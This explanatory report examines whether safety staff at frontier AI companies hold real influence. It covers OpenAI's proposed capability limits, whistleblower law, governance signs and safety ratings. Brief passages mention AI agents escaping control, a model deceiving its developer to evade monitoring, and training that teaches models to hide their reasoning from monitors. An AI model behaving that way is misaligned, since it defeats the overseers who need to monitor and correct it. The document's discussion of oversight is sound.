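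In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

They proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and raise it as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity, and a model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

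Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. The two men also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. So even if staff caused the proposal, it had not yet led to any limit.

The July letter is the most likely to have influenced Pachocki's proposal. Both were about slowing the whole industry together, and he signed the letter four months before he made the proposal. By the dismissed researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed too, so he knew that many colleagues would support him. But he was already one of the most powerful people at the company, and his signature may simply show that he held these views in July. The agents' escapes would have given him a reason to act on those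 views even without the letter. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want shared limits, because it says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Robinson had called for companies to show that they were safe before going further, and the proposal adopts a version of that idea. His essay is probably not the source, because many earlier safety frameworks, including OpenAI's own, also adopted a version of it.

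The dismissed researchers may have influenced the first threshold that Altman and Brockman proposed. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, and Korbak had been investigating why this worked less well on the Astra models. In their October letter, the three asked OpenAI not to build models that would be even harder to monitor. Eight weeks later, Altman and Brockman wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

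The letter probably didn't cause the proposal. In it, the three quoted Pachocki's own public statements that this kind of monitoring was fragile and getting worse, so he already agreed with them. But part of Balesni's job at OpenAI was to work with other companies on commitments to keep models possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives. If the three influenced the proposal, they most likely did it as employees, in private meetings.

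### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to specifically protect AI safety staff from employers who would punish them for speaking out. Whether it protects a person depends on her job, what she reports and whom she tells.

| Rules | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
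| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill from 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Federal officials, Congress or someone senior at the company |

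SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of model behaviour, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform the directors every quarter.

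Companies must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, if it does so outside a test of that behaviour and clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore not qualify.

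In Europe, a person normally has to report a breach to the company or an authority before going public, unless the danger is imminent or she has reason to fear retaliation. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on the most capable models, accepts anonymous reports. An employee in San Francisco can submit one, but European law would probably help her little if her American employer then dismissed her.

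Congress hadn't passed the federal bill when the Senate's talks on AI safety stalled in September. Older American laws cover some cases. Since Anthropic listed its shares, for example, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act has protected employees who report that the company is defrauding investors. An employee who thinks a company has lied to shareholders about its safety tests may therefore have better protection than one who thinks only that its next model is dangerous.

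Little of this would have helped the people who spoke out in 2026. Coxon trained models, so SB 53 probably didn't cover him. The law may have covered Robinson's job, but it doesn't protect an essay in a magazine. It almost certainly covered Korbak's job, but METR is a private non-profit, not one of the authorities to which the law lets staff report. Signing the July letter was probably the safest of these acts, even without the companies' endorsement, because California has long limited employers' control over their workers' political activity.

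### When the company is breaking no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

SB 53 closes part of this gap, since an employee can report a catastrophic danger even if the company has done nothing illegal. But suppose an evaluator's company follows its safety framework exactly and is about to train a model whose reasoning she can barely monitor. She thinks the training should wait, but she can't name a particular disaster that would follow. She can only say that her team would be less likely to see one coming. A court might not accept that as a specific and substantial danger.

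Even if it did, she might achieve nothing. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines from a company that breaks it, but gives no official the power to stop a lawful training run. The evaluator would keep her job, but the training would go ahead. The federal bill would cover more people, but her evidence would have to meet much the same standard.

Companies' own policies can cover more than the law does. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024 and has an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's 2024 framework let staff anonymously report suspected breaches of it, promised a route to the board, and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But an employee can report a breach only while the rule exists. If Anthropic had been developing a model it had promised to pause, an evaluator could have reported this as a breach in January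 2026, but not after the company dropped that promise in February.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering her. Under the code, one sign of a healthy attitude to risk is that a company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks, even if nobody has broken a rule. The code doesn't cover people who talk to METR or a journalist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

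An evaluator who has an alarming result but isn't sure of it mostly needs another expert to check it, and that expert may well work outside the company. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would burden the company very little, and would let the evaluator know in advance whether she could lose her job for asking for a second opinion.

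## Signs that separate influence from co-optation

To tell influence from co-optation, an outsider needs signs that would look different in the two cases. Clear rules on consulting outside experts would help an evaluator, but they don't separate the cases, because a careless company could write the same rules. The table lists eight signs, starting with those that seem to discriminate best. The order is a judgement, because nobody has tested the signs on companies where the safety staff's actual influence was known.

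| Sign | If staff have influence | If the company has co-opted them | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Costly decisions change after staff object | A launch moves by weeks, or the company drops a product it could have sold | Objections change the wording of reports but never a launch | Sworn testimony, launch dates, accounts from both sides |
| 2. The company keeps commitments when they bind | It stops when a model crosses a threshold | It rewrites the rule around that time | Saved copies of each safety framework |
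| 3. Someone independent of the product business can stop a release | A named person or committee can refuse, and has done so | Staff advise and a commercial leader decides | Safety frameworks, agreements with regulators |
| 4. Objectors keep their standing | They have similar work and prospects two years later | They lose projects or leave under a gag agreement | Former staff, court records, exit agreements |
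| 5. Lobbying matches what safety staff say | The company backs rules its staff think necessary, even expensive ones | It cites its staff as proof that rules are unnecessary | Lobbying registers, letters on bills |
| 6. Promised resources arrive | The team gets its chips and people on time | The team has to keep asking | Current and former staff |
| 7. Unfavourable findings come out | Launch reports include embarrassing failures | Reports include only problems the company has fixed | Launch reports compared with outside tests |
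| 8. Safety staff don't depend on product leaders | Someone else sets their pay and decides whether they keep their jobs | The head of the product does both | Contracts, questions at interview |

### Decisions and promises that cost something

The best sign is a costly decision that changes after staff object, because such a change is very close to what influence means. It corresponds to the new advantages in Gamson's table, so it needs little support from other studies. But it is hard to show that the staff caused the change. A company that always meant to launch in June could announce a May launch, then delay it by a month and cite safety. A claim of influence is more believable if staff objected in writing before the company had any other reason to wait, and if they confirm the claim themselves.

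Outsiders learn little from a company's commitment until keeping it goes against the company's interests, as the Australian companies' climate pledges showed. A company can also word a commitment so loosely that no action would break it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Some companies had also weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is sensibly revising a commitment or backing away from it.

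California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Delaying a major model by a month could easily cost more than that, so a company might save money by breaking its framework and launching on time.

### Who can stop a release

A passage about stopping doesn't set a company apart. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' policies, includes conditions for halting development and some form of oversight among the features they share. The useful detail is who can overrule whom. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) sets this out for the companies with published frameworks, as of June 2026:

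| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive, with the officer responsible for the policy | Usually unclear, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument for going ahead rests largely on rivals posing more risk |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, who can reject their Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
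| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" governance bodies, with no single decision-maker named | Unclear |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Unclear, though the board oversees compliance |
| xAI | Not defined | Nobody named |

None of these frameworks clearly gives safety staff the last word. A company could also fake this sign by giving a veto to someone who will never use it, or by making the veto apply only after employees have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished testing its model only after broad internal use.

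The bank studies support this sign only moderately, because a powerful risk officer may not use that power to prevent disasters. A veto that someone has used at least once is therefore much better evidence than written veto power alone.

### What happens to people who object

Companies' written promises to protect objectors are too similar to help much in telling influence from co-optation. The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy forbids retaliation. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of ten, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Yet Meta had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stopped a former director from promoting her memoir about the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. None scored above zero for measuring whether its reporting system worked.

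A company can fake tolerance by keeping one famous critic, much as President Johnson's administration kept its official dissenters. Listing everyone who objected to a launch and checking where they are two years later reveals more. The institute also suggests an anonymous survey, with a target of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The survey would be cheap, but someone outside the company should run it.

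The evidence for this sign comes mostly from interviews and individual disputes, and it is weaker than the evidence from banks. The sign still ranks fairly high because fear distorts the other signs. A company could truthfully report that it had never rejected an objection if its staff were too frightened to make one.

### Signs that work mainly as warnings

Lobbying, resources, publications and reporting lines can reveal co-optation more reliably than they can prove influence. Failing on one of them is probably important evidence of co-optation, but a company that passes may still ignore its safety staff.

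A gap between a company's lobbying and its staff's opinions is a warning sign with good historical support, since Exxon's leaders publicly contradicted their own scientists. Future of Life Institute reviewers saw a similar gap at Google DeepMind, whose chief executive talks about the dangers of AI while the company is "largely uncooperative on policy". A company could hide such a gap by endorsing a strict bill that has no chance of passing, or by letting a trade association do the opposing. Staff can also honestly disagree about a bill, so one mismatch isn't conclusive.

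OpenAI's superalignment team shows why a broken promise of resources matters, but generous funding doesn't prove that safety staff have influence. The Council for Tobacco Research paid its scientists generously, and cigarettes stayed as dangerous as before. An AI company could also meet a target for safety computing by counting the computing used by filters on its commercial products. The historical evidence for treating resources as a sign of influence is thin, and outsiders rarely see the budgets.

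Secrecy about unwelcome findings is a bad sign, but Exxon's record shows that publishing them may change nothing. A company can also publish selectively, and outside testers don't entirely solve this problem. OpenAI told the institute that testers need the company's approval to publish pre-release results, although METR, one such tester, said OpenAI's redactions hadn't changed its conclusions.

An independent reporting line comes last among these signs because companies can easily create one on paper. A safety officer may present to the board every quarter while the head of product sets her bonus. Support for it was also mixed in the studies of sustainability and diversity staff. Independent checks are rare at AI companies. Seven of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer.

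### Weak signs that people often cite

Even an exact count of safety staff is hard to interpret without knowing what they work on, though headcount is a popular measure because it sounds objective. When the institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese company, reported ten or more people working on immediate product safety, and received an overall grade of D-.

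Titles are weaker still, because appointing a safety leader costs a large company almost nothing.

Sincere staff are more likely to try to reduce risk, but their sincerity doesn't show whether anyone listens to them. Many of the tobacco industry's grantees sincerely believed that smoking killed people. The number of papers staff publish doesn't show this either, and it can understate their influence, because an evaluator who spends months getting a dangerous flaw fixed may publish nothing about it.

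### Quiet teams and loud departures

A safety team that never delays a launch may be powerless, or so effective that it never needs to. If evaluators join a project in January, engineers can fix a problem in February and launch in June as planned. The team's influence will then not appear under the first sign in the table.

Product staff can help an outsider distinguish these cases. An engineer who works with an effective team should be able to describe something she built differently because of it. If she has never heard of the team, its quietness is less reassuring. Most of the product managers who answered Ali and colleagues hadn't heard of the team at their own company.

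Resignations also produce false alarms. A company with 200 safety staff and annual turnover of 15% loses 30 a year even if nobody disagrees about safety. Some of those who leave will have quarrelled with a manager, and some will describe an ordinary quarrel as a matter of principle. A departure is better evidence if the person gives a reason that outsiders can check, if several people independently give the same reason, or if colleagues who stayed confirm it. For example, colleagues who stayed confirmed Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic's staff.

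Allegations of retaliation need the same care. A senior Google employee in London said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's misconduct, but a judge dismissed all her claims. Her case wasn't about AI safety, but it shows why an accusation shouldn't count as much as a finding. Most disputes at AI companies never reach a judge, so outsiders often have to record them as unknown.

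### Scoring OpenAI

OpenAI is a good test case because there is a lot of public evidence about it, much of it conflicting. The table covers 2025 and 2026 and shows how a fair-minded supporter and a fair-minded critic might read the same facts.

| Sign | Public evidence | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Costly decisions | It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns | Influence | Mixed, because a scandal had just broken |
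| 2. Commitments | It published a narrower framework to comply with new laws, but paused training when a coming model looked dangerous | Mixed | Co-optation |
| 3. Power to stop a release | A board committee can halt releases and has requested two delays | Influence | Mixed, because staff themselves can't |
| 4. Objectors | It dismissed three safety researchers, and earlier an executive who had opposed an erotica feature | Unknown | Co-optation |
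| 5. Lobbying | It opposed California's SB 53, but endorsed its employees' letter on pacing AI | Mixed | Co-optation |
| 6. Resources | No public figures for its safety teams | Unknown | Unknown |
| 7. Findings | It disclosed a training mistake that could have made models harder to monitor | Influence | Mixed, because it controls much of what testers publish |
| 8. Independence | Little public information on who sets safety staff's pay or can dismiss them | Unknown | Unknown |

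The training mistake in the seventh row is a good example of something a company might have preferred not to disclose. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well and hides what it is really doing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of harm. A critic can fairly reply that outsiders had to take its word for that.

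The supporter and the critic agree about what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra but disagree about whether OpenAI would have cancelled it if no scandal had been in the news. More documents might not settle that. A similar decision made when there was no such scandal would be much better evidence.

The supporter and the critic could settle more of their disagreement about the dismissals, because OpenAI has the relevant facts. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination. An independent lawyer could examine the files and publish a short conclusion without revealing secrets. Until someone does this, the supporter's "unknown" is easier to defend than the critic's "co-optation". Even so, four such cases in one year would make many employees more careful about what they say.

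Adding up the columns would be a mistake because the signs aren't equally informative, and a total would count the committee's two delays twice, as evidence for both the first and third signs. On the most important sign, OpenAI's safety staff did better in autumn 2026 than a fully co-opted team could have, but the evidence doesn't show that they could stop a launch their leaders badly wanted.

### What published ratings measure

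The Future of Life Institute's index is probably the best-known rating of AI companies' safety practices. For the latest edition, from July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators that range from models' scores on safety tests to companies' plans for controlling superintelligence. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

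About six of the 37 indicators deal with who makes decisions, how the company treats objectors or how it lobbies. None measures how often safety staff objected and what happened next. The overall score is an average of the six areas, so a company that went from an F to an A on governance would gain only 0.67 points, about the gap between Anthropic (2.66) and Google DeepMind (2.01).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+. The 2026 edition raised the grade to a B-, although Anthropic had since dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also credited the new framework's detail and its provision for outside reviews, which are improvements. Because the grade combines these things, a job candidate can't use it to judge whether the company will keep an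 expensive promise.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, both companies' training pauses and OpenAI's dismissals. Readers in December should therefore treat the index as a guide to companies' policies in the spring.

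Stelling and colleagues come closer to the question of power, because a quarter of their analysis covers governance, including who makes the final decision and who checks it. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 51%, so most could improve considerably by copying existing practices. But the researchers scored documents, and they warn that a company's practice may differ from them. They also focused more on whether commitments were present than on their quality.

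Other ratings assess the product. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This may help customers, but a company could score well because its product team wanted a polite model, even if the company ignored every safety objection to the launch.

A rating that measured the power of safety staff would need internal figures from each company on how many costly changes they had asked for and how many of those the company made. An auditor would have to check the figures, because otherwise the company could leave out the requests it refused.

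This may soon be more practical. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on advanced AI has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Whether the auditors can help with this will depend on what the companies let them see.

### A job offer

Suppose an evaluator at a government testing institute gets an offer from an invented frontier company. She would test whether its models sabotage code, starting on 1 February 2027. The salary is $400,000, and she would also receive $2 million in shares over four years. She can't find out everything about the company, but before she signs she is in an unusually good position to ask:

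- What did the team ask for in the past year, and which requests did the company refuse?
- When did the team last try to delay a launch, and what happened?
- Who can overrule the team, and does that person have to give reasons in writing?
- Who will set my bonus, and who could dismiss me or move me to another team?
- How much computing power did the team request last quarter, and how much did it get?
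- Which outside experts may I consult about a worrying result, and what may I tell them?
- May I read the exit agreement now, and talk to two people who have left the team?
- Will the company use my name in its publicity or lobbying?

A high approval rate doesn't show that a safety team can delay a launch. Suppose a company granted 24 of its safety team's 30 requests last year, but refused all four that would have moved a launch date. All 24 approvals were among the 26 requests that wouldn't have delayed anything.

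This looks like co-optation, but four refusals are too few to be sure. The manager explains that later tests showed that two of the four worries were mistaken. The evaluator then calls the person who raised the other two and has since left. She says that nobody gave her a reason for those refusals, but also that the team's smaller requests had led to fixes for some serious flaws. The evaluator thinks the job is still worth trying, provided she will notice if it goes wrong.

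At her request, the company promises the team 500 more chips by the end of June and agrees to give her shares every quarter from the start, worth $125,000 each time at today's price. Under the original offer, she would have had to stay a full year to get her first $500,000, which could have made it very tempting to overlook a problem in the tenth month.

Before her first day, she writes down three conditions for leaving:

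- **30 June 2027:** The team has at least 400 of the 500 chips. If it doesn't, she complains in writing, and leaves on 30 September unless they have arrived.
- **31 October 2027:** The report on the company's autumn model includes every serious failure her team found, apart from details that would help an attacker. If the company has left one out and won't correct the report within a month, she leaves.
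- **1 March 2028:** The company has accepted at least one request that delayed a launch or cost it a substantial amount. If it has refused two or more and accepted none, she leaves by the end of the month.

The last condition is the most important and the easiest to get wrong. It wouldn't apply if the team made no expensive requests that year because the models were fine. Or the company might rightly refuse two bad requests. She therefore decides to count only requests that an engineer outside the safety team also thought reasonable. This makes the condition less likely to be met, but she will find it harder to explain away if it is.

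She should also check that she could find other work if she left the company. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone from an AI company, especially someone who still has a financial stake in it. Before she resigns from the testing institute, she could ask whether it would rehire her in a year and whether she would have to sell her shares first.
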